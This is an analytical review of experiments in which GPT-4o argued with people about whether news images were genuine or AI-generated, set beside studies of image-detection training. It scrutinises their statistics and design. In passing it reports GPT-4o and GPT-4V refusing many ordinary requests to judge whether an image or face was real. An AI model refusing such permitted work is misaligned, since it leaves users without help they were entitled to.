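The figures for the persuasion prompt with the image and no search cannot all be correct. They imply four right answers and eleven refusals, or fifteen responses to fourteen requests. The published accuracy of two thirds among answered requests would fit either two right answers with eleven refusals or four right answers with eight refusals. GPT-4o did badly in either case, so the misprint hardly matters.

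The researchers chose the combined prompt with search results and the image for the experiment because GPT-4o always answered correctly with it and never refused. Without the search, the same prompt led to 6 correct answers out of 14, five wrong answers and three refusals, so the search had been preventing errors as well as refusals.

Much of GPT-4o's accuracy came from search. With search results and no image, it got 11 of 14 judgements right under every prompt. Adding the image raised this to 14 under the combined prompt but lowered it to 10 under each of the other two. Even with so few judgements, the effect of search is unlikely to be luck. Removing search from the combined prompt made eight correct answers wrong and corrected none. If search made no difference, eight changes would all go in the same direction about once in 128 tries. Removing the image made three correct answers wrong,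 and three changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four.

One reason is that news is recent. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the data used to pre-train the model's text and voice capabilities. If the McDonald's picture shows Trump's campaign stop of October 2024, GPT-4o could not have learned of the event from that data, and without a search it would have had to judge the story by how strange it seemed. Search can also help expose fabrications, because finding no reports of an event is a reason to doubt that it happened.

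A much larger test confirms that GPT-4o was sometimes poor at judging authenticity from the picture. In *MiRAGeNews*, which introduced the image collection of that name, Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o images and captions without a search. It correctly identified every genuine pair but only 3.6% of the fabrications that used Midjourney images. It detected between 80% and 86% of fabrications with images from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's own generator, so its ability to detect a synthetic picture depended heavily on which program had made it.

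The refusals depend partly on wording. When Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4V whether a face was real or AI-generated, it refused 96% of the time, compared with 5% when they asked it to find and locate signs of synthesis. The combined prompt may have drawn fewer refusals for a similar reason. With the image and no search, GPT-4o gave four more answers to the combined prompt than to the artefact prompt, but only one more correct answer.

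A perfect score on 14 judgements is also weaker evidence than it looks, especially when it comes from the best of twelve combinations. On the 55 items the researchers later screened for the month-long experiment, the system was right 89% of the time. A system with that accuracy would get all 14 judgements right about one time in five.

### The results

Participants' average accuracy on the four items they discussed rose from about 60% before the conversations to about 90% after them. On the unseen items, accuracy was again about 60%.

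Rani and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which checks whether several averages differ by more than chance would produce, and found that the three did (F = 39.28, p < 0.001). In pairwise comparisons, the rise in accuracy on the discussed items was much larger than chance would be likely to produce (t = 7.16, p < 0.001), but accuracy on the new items did not differ detectably from the starting level (p = 0.88).

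These figures combine real and fabricated items, although people may be much better at judging one than the other. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 112 graduate students judged image-caption pairs, and the majority view of three students decided each pair. They recognised 97% of the genuine pairs but only 46% of the generated ones. The combined figure in the single-session experiment doesn't show whether the conversations mainly restored belief in genuine pictures or exposed fabrications. However, growing suspicion of all images can't explain the gain.

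### What caused the gain

The conversations almost certainly caused most of the gain in accuracy. The share of wrong answers fell from about 40% to about 10% within minutes, and it is hard to see what else in the session could have done that. But there was no control group that rated the items twice without a conversation, so nobody knows how much of the gain, if any, came from participants correcting themselves on a second look.

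It is less clear which part of the conversation mattered. Participants received a correct answer, the evidence for it, and a chance to object, all from the same source. The answer alone might have been enough for many participants. In Guo and colleagues' experiment on realistic AI images, a plain label cut average belief in false headlines by about half. A comparison group that saw only GPT-4o's answer, or only the search results, would have shown what three rounds of discussion added.

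Larger experiments have enough participants for such comparisons. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports a randomised experiment with 2,159 people in the United States, which could isolate the effect of seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks. Splitting the 80 participants in the news-image experiment into several groups would have left each group small, but a single comparison group of 40 could have been enough to detect a difference as large as 30 points.

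The choice of system also limits what the result shows. Because the researchers picked the combination that had classified their sample perfectly, participants could have reached close to 90% accuracy simply by accepting its answers. The remaining 10% might reflect participants who resisted a correct argument, or conversations in which GPT-4o made a mistake, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Rani and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o was right during the conversations. The experiment therefore measures how readily people accept an answer that is usually or always correct. The 90% figure would overestimate accuracy with a chatbot that errs on one item in nine, as this system did on the 55 items.

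The choice of items may also have made the gain larger. The researchers chose them because they were misleading, which left plenty of mistakes to correct. Searches also work best for items like an odd but true story about a famous politician, because so many outlets cover it. GPT-4o would have found much less about a picture from a small town that only one local paper had reported on. There were also only eight items. Recruiting 800 people instead of 80 would have measured the effect on these eight more precisely, but would not have shown whether it holds for other pictures.

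### What the result on new items can show

A p-value of 0.88 is compatible with a small improvement on the new items. The published gain of about 30 points, with a t-value of 7.16, implies a standard error of about four points. If the comparison with the new items is similarly precise, the true change could lie anywhere from about eight points worse to eight points better. That would make it very unlikely that even a third of the 30-point gain carried over to new items.

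The comparison also assumes that the new items were as hard as the discussed ones. Rani and colleagues do not say where the new items came from. If they were the other four of the original eight, the random draw largely controls for difficulty. If they were a separate set, harder items could have hidden some learning, or easier ones a decline. Fatigue may also have lowered the scores, since the new items came last. A control group would have accounted for both difficulty and fatigue.

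A simpler reason to expect little transfer from this system is that GPT-4o's most useful evidence came from searching the web, while participants in the final test had only a headline and a picture. GPT-4o had roughly the same information when it got 6 of 14 right with the combined prompt. The experiment did not measure whether anyone had picked up the habit of searching.

Participants may also have needed more practice. They had twelve rounds of conversation in total, and Rani and colleagues suggest that longer exposure might affect learning. The researchers also wanted to test participants again after a week and a month, because a single session could not show whether the corrected judgements lasted. Their next experiment spread the conversations over four weeks.

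## The month-long experiment with repeated sessions

Rani and colleagues presented their second experiment in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. The same people had three sessions with GPT-4o in four weeks, so that any skill they picked up would have time to show. Accuracy on the discussed items rose sharply in every session. Unassisted accuracy did not improve over the month, and it fell on new items shown at the end of a session. Rani and colleagues concluded that using the chatbot may weaken people's own ability to spot fabrications. But nobody in the experiment did the same task without AI, and other explanations fit the results about as well.

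### Three sessions in four weeks

The researchers recruited 105 adults from the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific. They analysed data from the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. Their average age was 40, and about three quarters lived in the United States. Participants received $8 per session and a $3 bonus for finishing all three, so they did not earn more by answering carefully.

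The sessions took place at weeks 0, 2 and 4 and followed the same order. Participants judged four news items alone, discussed each one with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds, and judged it again. They then judged four new items without GPT-4o. In the second and third sessions, this last part also included two items from the previous session.

| Judgements per participant | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
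| Items judged alone at the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same items after discussion | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New items judged alone at the end | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Items from the previous session, judged alone at the end | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The experiment therefore measured participants' unassisted accuracy twice in each session, before the day's conversations and minutes after them. Only the judgements at the start of week 0 come from people who had not yet talked to the system.

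### The items and the conversations

The researchers drew 55 items at random from MiRAGeNews, the collection of real and AI-generated image-caption pairs. The items covered elections, protests, court proceedings, diplomacy, health and disasters. They asked their system for a one-word answer on each item, "Real" or "Fake", and compared it with the label in the collection. They dropped the six items that the system got wrong and used the other 49. Pictures that GPT-4o misclassifies may often fool people too, so the remaining set was probably somewhat easier.

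Rani and colleagues print three of the conversations. One concerned a genuine photograph of people voting in a village in Kyrgyzstan. The participant was 60% confident that it was fake, because the soldiers made it look staged. GPT-4o replied that news outlets had reported the vote and that soldiers often guard polling stations in politically unstable places. It then answered questions about the building and the election, and the participant ended up 100% confident that the photograph was real.

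Another participant correctly judged a picture of the reassembled wreckage of TWA Flight 800 to be real, with 50% confidence. GPT-4o confirmed in its first message that the picture was real, and the participant's confidence rose to 100%. This conversation does not raise measured accuracy, because the participant's answer was right both before and after it.

In the remaining conversation, the fabricated item described the World Economic Forum in Davos as a meeting where the world's wealthiest people plan further exploitation of the financial system. The participant was 60% confident that the item was fake. GPT-4o spent the conversation explaining what the forum does, who founded it and why. It did not discuss the picture or state whether the item was fake, but the participant's confidence rose to 75%.

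Removing the six items left only those that GPT-4o had classified correctly when asked for a single word. This did not guarantee that its replies would support the correct answer throughout a conversation, and in the Davos example they hardly supported any answer. The experiment therefore comes close to testing a model that is always right, but some participants may have received less help than the screening suggests.

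### Accuracy on the discussed items

Accuracy on the discussed items rose by 22.4 percentage points at week 0, 15.3 at week 2 and 26.1 at week 4, an average of 21.3. Participants changed 81.14% of the judgements that were wrong at first and kept 98.68% of those that were right.

These figures, including the average gain of 21.3 points, are consistent with accuracy rising from about 73% before the conversations to about 94% after them. Out of every 100 judgements, about 27 would be wrong at first. The conversations would correct 22 of those and leave five uncorrected, and one right answer would become wrong.

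The starting accuracy of 73% is also close to the average of about 72% that Huang and colleagues' students scored on MiRAGeNews across genuine and generated pairs. Nearly all of the students' mistakes were on the generated pairs. If the participants in the month-long experiment were similar, most of their mistakes came from believing fabrications, and most of the corrections were of those mistakes.

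Random guessing cannot explain these corrections, because it would also have changed about half of the right answers to wrong ones, and these participants changed just over 1%. Some might have corrected a mistake on a second look without any conversation, as in the single-session experiment, but this probably explains little of the 21-point gain.

The conversations improved accuracy by 3.6 points more at week 4 than at week 0. But accuracy at the start of the session was 6.8 points lower at week 4, so accuracy after the conversations was still about three points lower than at week 0. Rani and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have become more persuasive over the month, but the larger gain seems instead to reflect a larger number of initial mistakes.

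### Accuracy on items judged alone

The 6.8-point fall in accuracy at the start of the session was not statistically significant (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7). On new items at the end of the session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0, a significant fall (p < 0.001).

The researchers obtained the 15.3-point figure by fitting a straight line through the three weeks, with a separate baseline for each participant. The line falls by 7.7 points every two weeks, or about 15 points over the month. They also report a direct comparison of week 4 with week 0 (F = 12.40), but this adds no further evidence because it is equivalent to the test of the slope (t = −3.52, which squared is 12.4).

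They fitted the same kind of line to fabricated and real items separately. The next table converts the slopes into changes over the whole month. The first interval is published, and the others were calculated from the published slopes and t-values.

| Unassisted judgements | Change from week 0 to week 4 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session, all items | −6.8 | −15.3 to +1.7 |
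| End of session, all new items | −15.3 | −24 to −7 |
| End of session, fabricated items | −26 | −37 to −15 |
| End of session, real items | −3 | −15 to +9 |

Accuracy at the end of the session fell almost entirely because participants mistook many more AI-generated items for real ones after the third set of conversations than after the first. Their accuracy on genuine items hardly changed.

The participants may have become less suspicious without becoming worse at telling the two kinds of item apart. The result looks like a loss of discernment because people who had only become more trusting should also have accepted more of the genuine items, but these participants may have had little room to do so. Huang and colleagues' students judged 97% of genuine pairs and 46% of fabricated pairs correctly. If the participants began at the same level and then became more willing to answer "real", so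 that their accuracy on fabrications fell by 26 points to 20%, signal detection theory predicts that their accuracy on genuine pairs would rise to between 99% and 100%, which is too small a rise for the experiment to have detected.

The conversations could conceivably have had that effect. Half of the discussed items were genuine, and in conversations like the one about Kyrgyzstan, GPT-4o told people that their suspicions were unfounded. A person who hears this several times may become more reluctant to call a strange picture fake.

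### Did the chatbot weaken people's judgement?

Rani and colleagues think that participants came to trust the AI to check the news for them and grew less vigilant themselves. In their conclusion, they write that persuasive AI systems "undermine long-term independent judgment". To support this, they cite a 2025 observational study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. They also report that participants expressed agreement with GPT-4o more often over the weeks.

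Some accounts for the public overstate the result. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that unassisted performance fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started". That fall is measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already discussed four items with GPT-4o. Accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than before they had used the system, and that difference could be due to chance.

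The fall over the month cannot show that heavier chatbot use does more harm, because the researchers gave everyone the same three sessions and did not assign some people to use the chatbot more than others. Yet MIT Media Lab's summary for general readers, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, states that some people got worse the more they used chatbots. Mansoor writes in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* that participants became worse when they relied on AI too much.

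#### A fall at both ends of the session

Only the fall in performance at the end of sessions was significant, which seems to favour reduced effort over a lost skill as the explanation. A lost skill should make people perform worse whenever they judge items alone, including at the start of a session, while reduced effort might affect only the end, when GPT-4o had just given them four answers.

The difference between the two falls could be due to chance. It is 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way (treating the two estimates as independent). If accuracy had fallen by the same amount at the start and end of the session, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in six. A fall of around 11 points at both times would fit the data well. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the decline was a brief effect of the conversations or something that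 affected the whole session.

#### Harder pictures

The difficulty of a session's items could affect results for the whole session. The project's public code and data, MIT Media Lab's *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment*, include separate image files for each phase of the study. If every session had its own set, each set contained about 16 of the 49 items, around eight of them fabricated. A few unusually convincing fabrications at week 4 would then have lowered everyone's accuracy at once.

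The regression behind the published margins of error accounts for some people being better judges than others, but not for some pictures being harder than others. If sixty people fall for the same picture, they count almost as sixty separate pieces of evidence that skills have declined, even though one convincing picture may explain all sixty errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy on individual fabrications varies with a standard deviation of 25 points, so that some fool most people and others fool almost nobody. Two random sets of eight would then differ in average difficulty by 12 points or more about one time in three. Including this uncertainty would increase the margin of error on the 26-point fall from 11 points to about 27, just enough to include no change.

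The gains from the conversations are weak evidence that the sets varied in difficulty. If GPT-4o corrected the same share of mistakes in every session, gains of 22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 points would correspond to starting accuracies of about 71%, 80% and 67%. Sets of unequal difficulty could easily produce this rise and fall, but a steady loss of skill would not. The conversations at week 2 may also have corrected a smaller share of mistakes.

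Rani and colleagues could have avoided the problem by counterbalancing the items across the three sessions.

#### Fatigue and dropout

Tiredness at the end of a session could explain the decline only if it got worse over the month. That is plausible, since people may have been bored by the third round of the same task. The sessions also became slightly longer. The number of items judged at the end rose from four to six, and people exchanged 9% more messages with GPT-4o in week 4 than in week 0.

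However, fatigue doesn't explain the pattern of mistakes especially well. If tired people were guessing, their accuracy on genuine items would have fallen too, but it hardly changed. Fatigue is a better explanation if tired people tend to answer "real" unless something catches their eye, because most people who look less closely at a picture will miss a distorted hand but can still recognise an ordinary photograph.

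Dropout cannot explain the fall, because the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout. However, it leaves out more than a third of those recruited.

#### What participants thought had happened

Rani and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI had taught them to identify false information, and compared their answers at week 0 with those at week 4. They sorted all 67 people into five groups, including 14 "Dependency Developers", who seemed to move from thinking for themselves to accepting what the AI told them, and 18 "Progressive Learners", who began sceptical and came to feel that they were learning.

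The evidence for growing dependence is thin. The example for the first group is participant 48, who wrote at week 4 that the chatbot had done the checking and that they had been "fairly passive". But Rani and colleagues also quote the same answers as an example of "Growing Skeptics", people who became more critical of the AI, so the answers are not strong evidence for either description.

They also write that the 18 learners felt more capable while their performance declined, and MIT News repeats this. But the decline they refer to is the average for all 67 participants, so it does not show that these 18 people got worse. Some of them may really have learned something, such as the participant who described checking whether other credible sources carried a story.

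#### What a control group would have added

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a comparison group that didn't use AI. If that group's accuracy on new items had also fallen by about 15 points, the likely cause would be harder pictures or general fatigue. Steady accuracy in that group would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot caused the drop.

With another 67 people, the researchers could have estimated the difference between the two groups' declines to within about 12 points. This would probably have been enough to detect a 15-point effect but not a 5-point one.

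For now, the evidence that conversations fail to improve unassisted judgement is stronger than the evidence that they harm it. Three sessions produced no sign of improvement at either point of measurement, and the 95% interval for the start of the session excludes a gain of two points or more. Even this conclusion assumes that the later items were about as hard as the earlier ones, since much harder items could have hidden a real improvement.

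### How many judgements the results rest on

Rani and colleagues report 4,536 ratings, 1,512 in each of the three parts of the session. These totals do not match the design. Each participant made 36 judgements, excluding repeated items, so 67 people would produce 2,412 ratings, or 2,680 with the repeated items. Even if all 105 recruits had finished, they would have produced 3,780 ratings, excluding repeated items.

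The published total of 4,536 ratings is exactly what 126 people would produce with 36 judgements each. A possible explanation is that it includes a second group of participants, although this is a guess. In the project's public repository, MIT Media Lab describes one script for the "persuasive condition" and another that compares two conditions, but the paper describes only one condition. Any second group presumably had a different kind of conversation, since the paper lists the absence of a group without AI among its limitations.

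Rani and colleagues report 7,203 exchanges and an average of nine turns per item, but these figures do not show whether the total covers 67 people or 126. For 67 people, the total works out to nine exchanges per item, the most that the system allowed. For 126, it works out to nearly five exchanges per item, or between nine and ten separate messages. Either result could match the published average, depending on whether a turn is an exchange or a single message.

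The main result on new items must rest on about 657 ratings, not 1,512. The researchers report 589 residual degrees of freedom for the regression behind this result, which is the number of ratings minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. It estimates 68 quantities: a baseline for each of the 67 participants and one slope. If all 67 had judged four new items in each of three sessions, there would be 804 ratings. The researchers excluded items that participants said they had seen before, which may account for the difference.

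The margins of error are already based on the smaller number, so the discrepancy does not make the fall in accuracy less certain. But readers cannot tell from the paper exactly whose judgements the total covers. If there was a second group that saw the same items in the same weeks, its results would help explain the decline. A similar fall in both groups would suggest harder items or fatigue, while a fall only among people who had the persuasive conversations would suggest that those conversations caused it.

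### The missing result on retention

None of these results shows whether the corrections themselves lasted. But participants saw two items from the previous session again at weeks 2 and 4, and Rani and colleagues write that they included these items to assess retention.

They rightly excluded these items from their analysis of new items, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports a separate result for them. The repository's list of outputs from the main analysis includes changes within and between sessions and separate results for real and fabricated items, but no results on retention.

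The experiment should include 268 repeated judgements, two from each of 67 people in each of two sessions. Only those that began as mistakes and were then corrected could show whether a correction lasted. If participants had discussed all of these items and about 27% of their first judgements were wrong, roughly 73 would have begun as mistakes, and the conversations would have corrected about 60 of those. An estimate from 60 judgements would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish a correction that usually lasts from one that usually disappears, but not to measure gradual fading.

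The paper describes the repeated items only as ones that participants had encountered in the preceding session, so some may have been items that they judged alone at the end and never discussed. Those items could not show whether a correction had lasted, but comparing them with the corrected items would help researchers distinguish lasting corrections from lucky guesses. Suppose participants gave the right answer two weeks later for 70% of the items on which GPT-4o had corrected them, and for 40% of the items that they had misjudged and never discussed. The 30-point gap would be a rough estimate of how much of the correction survived.

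The repository includes raw exports from the study. If these contain the repeated judgements, somebody could calculate the missing result without running another experiment.

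## Can conversation or training teach people to judge images unaided?

On average, people's unassisted judgement did not improve over the month of conversations with GPT-4o, but some conversations may have taught people more than others. Rani and colleagues looked for this in their transcripts and found that people judged new items somewhat better after conversations that included guiding questions. The evidence is weak, and a later experiment with a chatbot that mainly asks questions found no lasting benefit. Showing people annotated examples of AI-generated images does help them detect new ones, at least when they are tested immediately afterwards.

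### What GPT-4o did in the conversations

Rani and colleagues had a language model read each dialogue and identify which of 21 strategies GPT-4o had used, such as asking about flaws in the image or giving away the answer (their appendix defines 25). For fabricated items, they calculated how strongly each strategy correlated with accuracy before, during and after the conversation. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

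| Strategy | Records with the strategy | r with accuracy during the conversation | r with accuracy on new items afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 40 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Probing deeper over several messages | 44 | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Pointing to flaws in the image | 11 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Drawing on the person's experience | 33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Playing devil's advocate | 6 | −0.56 | −0.24 |
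| Asking about confidence | 21 | −0.11 | −0.42 |

Questions that guided people's reasoning, such as which details they could verify, were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation and higher accuracy afterwards (p = 0.047). Rani and colleagues think these guiding questions slow people down at first but help them learn. Asking people about their confidence was associated with lower accuracy afterwards (p = 0.003), perhaps because it made them doubt their judgement.

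There are several reasons not to rely on these correlations. The published counts and percentages imply only 48 records, although the design called for about 400 conversations about fabricated items. Rani and colleagues may have combined conversations by participant or by item. Guiding questions appeared in 40 of the 48 records, so the result depends on a comparison with the other eight. The 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.53.

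They also tested 21 strategies. With three measures of accuracy, there could be 63 correlations, of which about three would reach significance by chance. The published p-values are not corrected for this. A standard correction for just the 21 correlations with later accuracy would require p below 0.0024, and neither result meets that threshold.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. The researchers planned to leave out strategies with fewer than ten positive cases, but they kept devil's advocate, which has only six and shows the largest correlation in the table. In all three conversations they print, the system asks for a confidence rating at the start and the end, so it is unclear how the 21 records in which the judge found a question about confidence differed from the rest.

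The most serious problem is that GPT-4o chose its own strategies. Its use of guiding questions correlated more strongly with people's accuracy before the conversation (r = 0.46) than after it (r = 0.29), and a conversation cannot improve judgements people have already made. Rani and colleagues suggest that people learned from the questions over the four weeks, which is possible because later sessions followed earlier conversations. But GPT-4o may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well and given the answer to people who were wrong. Giving away the answer at the start was indeed correlated with lower accuracy beforehand (r = −0.31). If GPT-4o did choose its strategies this way, people who received guiding questions would do better afterwards even if the questions taught them nothing.

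### Agreeing with the chatbot and feeling taught

To see whether people were becoming dependent on GPT-4o, the researchers also counted keywords for agreement, independent thinking and probing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, produced the keyword lists from transcripts. By this measure, participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4 (a figure caption gives the starting value as 23.0%), while their independent thinking stayed near 7%.

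The lists are crude. "Yes", "okay" and "true" count as agreement. GPT-4o often ended a message by asking whether its explanation had helped, so a polite "yes" would count as agreeing with it. The list for independent thinking includes "I think" and "maybe", but also "I'm confused". It would miss a participant who worked out a good reason and stated it without one of these phrases. Since the researchers had removed the items that GPT-4o misclassified, more agreement could just mean that people were recognising good evidence.

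GPT-4o's behaviour also changed. Its probing of participants fell from 36.0% in week 0 to 24.7% in week 2, and was 25.7% in week 4. If questions help people learn, the later conversations may have taught less than the first ones. This is another reason not to attribute changes over the month to the participants alone.

Participants' accounts of the experience varied. Besides the 18 "Progressive Learners", who came to feel they were learning, and the 14 "Dependency Developers", the researchers counted 12 "Consistently Collaborative Learners", who were positive about the AI throughout, 15 "Persistent Self-Reliant Learners", who used it mainly to check their own conclusions, and eight "Growing Skeptics". The groups overlap, since participant 6 appears as both a Growing Skeptic and a Persistent Self-Reliant Learner.

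Of the 67 participants, 30 were Progressive or Collaborative Learners, so many people felt they were learning even though average unassisted accuracy did not rise. That feeling is therefore poor evidence of learning, although the researchers do not report accuracy for each group.

Some participants may have learned something the test could not measure. Two, for example, described learning to check sources. According to GPT-4o's instructions, users could not look up information during the conversation. If the same rule applied to the unassisted test, these two participants could not have checked sources there.

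### Experiments with questions

Danry, who co-led the month-long experiment, had earlier studied teaching through questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues turned an AI's explanations into questions and asked 210 people to judge whether statements were logically valid. Some people received the AI's questions, some received its recommendation with an ordinary explanation, and some received no feedback. Those who received questions were better at recognising logically flawed statements than either of the other groups. But they had the AI's help while they judged, so this result does not show that they could reason better later on their own.

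Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, came closer to testing that. They ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, India and Singapore using genuine photographs with false captions, which neither of the news-image experiments with GPT-4o set out to test. One photograph, of a 2020 parade supporting Donald Trump in an Amish part of Ohio, was captioned with the false claim that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

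The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that asked them questions, a written fact-check, links to sources without an explanation, or a control group that saw unrelated news. The chatbot, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, followed five steps. It asked people to compare the picture with the caption, compare the caption with the evidence, consider the source, and consider the surrounding evidence, and then it summarised the findings. It was supposed to withhold its verdict until the end.

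Immediately after the interventions, people in the chatbot group scored 3.27 for accuracy on a five-point scale, compared with 3.21 in the control group (p = .023). The groups given the written fact-check (3.23) or the links (3.22) did not differ detectably from the control group. All three interventions reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about 0.15 points on another five-point scale.

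The gain in accuracy is tiny, and part of it may come from general suspicion. The paper describes all six items as false or misleading, although its scoring rules also cover true ones. If all six are false or misleading, people could score higher just by doubting everything they saw.

A week later, people judged items without help. The chatbot group's accuracy had fallen by 0.10 points relative to the control group's (p = .090), while the other two groups had hardly changed relative to the control. The chatbot group had started about 0.06 points ahead, so this fall would leave it only about 0.04 behind, a difference that chance could easily explain. Jaidka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the chatbot's advantage had reversed, and that in India the chatbot may even have harmed judgements of claims it had never discussed. The results for individual countries do not show consistent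 harm. On items from later in the follow-up session, the chatbot group did slightly worse than the control group in India (p = .086) and better in the United States (p = .064). The experiment gives no sign of a lasting benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

It may also have been a poor test of questioning, because many people engaged very little. Conversations averaged 3.4 messages, while the paper's two examples contain nine and eleven. Even if that average counts only the participants' messages, some people must have stopped before the end. In Singapore, the median time on the fact-checking page was under a minute. One American, asked to describe the Amish photograph, replied, "I believe that was a good topic." People could move on after answers like this, so the questions didn't necessarily make them think.

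The experiment also doesn't show whether a chatbot that asks questions works better than one that argues for the correct answer, because no comparison group talked to the second kind. Those groups received text, links or unrelated news. If the chatbot group had done much better than the readers of the fact-check, the cause could have been the questions or simply having a conversation.

### Training with examples

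A more direct way to teach people is to show them what to look for and then test them on new images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. An expert gave a 30-minute remote presentation with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. It covered five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, an overly polished style, objects that could not work, violations of physics such as wrong shadows, and details that did not fit the culture or period. The real images contained ordinary photographic defects, such as compression marks, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as a sign of AI.

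Each analyst judged about 40 images before the presentation and another 40 after it, for a total of 2,544 judgements. The images showed people in portraits, full-length shots and groups, with no headlines or captions. Half the analysts saw set A first and half saw set B first.

Kamali and colleagues report that the training raised overall accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, with a rise of 14 points for real images and 4 points for AI-generated ones. A larger gain on real images would be unusual, since earlier training often made people better at catching fakes but more likely to reject real pictures.

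However, these figures mainly reflect the difference in difficulty between sets A and B, not the effect of the training. The researchers subtracted the gain of the group that saw set A first from the gain of the group that saw set B first. Both groups had received the training, so the subtraction removes any effect it had on both. If the training had done nothing and set A were five points easier, the group that moved from A to B would fall by five points and the group that moved from B to A would rise by five. The subtraction would then give a training effect of ten points.

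The effect of the training is the average of the two groups' gains. The published regression coefficients give this average to within about a point.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average change (points) | Approximate 95% interval | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 76% | +6 | +2 to +9 | +9 |
| Real | 64% | 67% | +3 | −4 to +10 | +14 |
| AI-generated | 78% | 86% | +8 | +3 to +13 | +4 |

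The training therefore seems to have helped, but mostly with AI-generated images. A separate analysis in the paper, which does average the two orders, supports this. The analysts' sensitivity, d′, rose by 0.36 (p = .003), and they became slightly more inclined to answer "AI-generated", though not significantly. A gain mostly on real images should have made them less inclined to give that answer. The paper's most striking result, a 40-point gain on portraits, relies on the same subtraction and is probably due largely to the choice of portraits in each set.

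All 32 analysts took the training, so practice could also have contributed to the gain. The second test came right after the presentation, and the researchers did not test retention, so we don't know whether the gain would have lasted a week.

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five kinds of training with no training and followed up after two weeks. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed the results of 1,112. One group read short descriptions of common flaws, and another read the same descriptions next to AI-generated pictures that illustrated them. A third group played a game in which they looked for the flaws. A fourth judged ten images and learned after each one whether they were right, and a fifth read how image generators work. Everybody, including the untrained control group,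 then judged ten AI-generated images and five real ones without help.

People who saw the illustrated descriptions identified 74% of the AI-generated images, compared with 69% for those who saw only the text and 61% for the control group. The other three kinds of training made no detectable difference.

People in the feedback group learned the right answer ten times and were no better at judging new images (60%). Persuasive dialogues may have the same limitation. Most conversations with GPT-4o also gave reasons, but many of those reasons came from a web search and were about the particular event.

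The illustrated training may have reduced accuracy on real images, which was 80% in that group and 84% in the control group. Geissler and colleagues conclude that none of the training made people more sceptical of real images, but their test for this was inconclusive. For the illustrated training, the data are compatible with anything from a slight gain in accuracy to a loss of nine points. If real and AI-generated images count equally, accuracy rose from about 73% to 77%, far less than the 13-point gain on AI-generated images alone.

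After two weeks, 764 people judged another set of images. Those who had seen the illustrated descriptions identified 68% of the AI-generated ones, against 64% in the control group, a difference that was no longer significant. Some of the benefit may have lasted, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of about five points from chance. The control group's accuracy hardly changed between the two sessions, so practice is less likely to explain much of the analysts' improvement.

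This kind of training is also useful in fewer cases than a conversation with web search. It teaches people to spot visible flaws, which does little to help them detect false captions and helps with AI-generated images only as long as generators keep producing such flaws.

### How to compare teaching with persuading

A fair comparison would randomly assign people to two versions of the same chatbot, one that argues for the correct answer and one that asks questions. Both versions would use the same model, images and search results, and both would reveal the correct answer by the end so that neither group had more information. A third group would look at the same images for the same amount of time without AI. A fourth could receive illustrated descriptions of flaws, because the chatbot would be hard to justify as a teaching tool if people learned less from it than from a few pages of examples.

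The questioning chatbot would have to ask useful questions, which ordinary models often fail to do. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, examined simulated lessons about faulty arguments in which GPT-4o played both teacher and student. The teacher repeated the student's points without adding anything in 60% of the lessons, and never explicitly challenged the student in 53%. The researchers then built a tutor that first works out whether an argument lacks evidence, relies on an unstated assumption or contains a clear flaw, and chooses its reply accordingly. Twenty people tried the tutor and rated it above ordinary chatbots. They thought it taught well, but the month-long experiment gives reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of learning.

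Whether a chatbot teaches people or only persuades them may also depend more on which mistake it addresses than on whether it asks questions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment, not about misinformation, in which the AI explained how its reasoning differed from the answer a person was likely to give. This improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing their accuracy. For a news image, the chatbot might explain that people often call a picture fake because the event is strange, and then show why strangeness is a poor guide.

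Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gradually withdraw its help. It would demonstrate the whole checking procedure on one image, then leave out more steps with each new image and ask the person to supply them. It would spread these lessons over time. Their experiment gave people the full procedure every time, so it did not test this approach.

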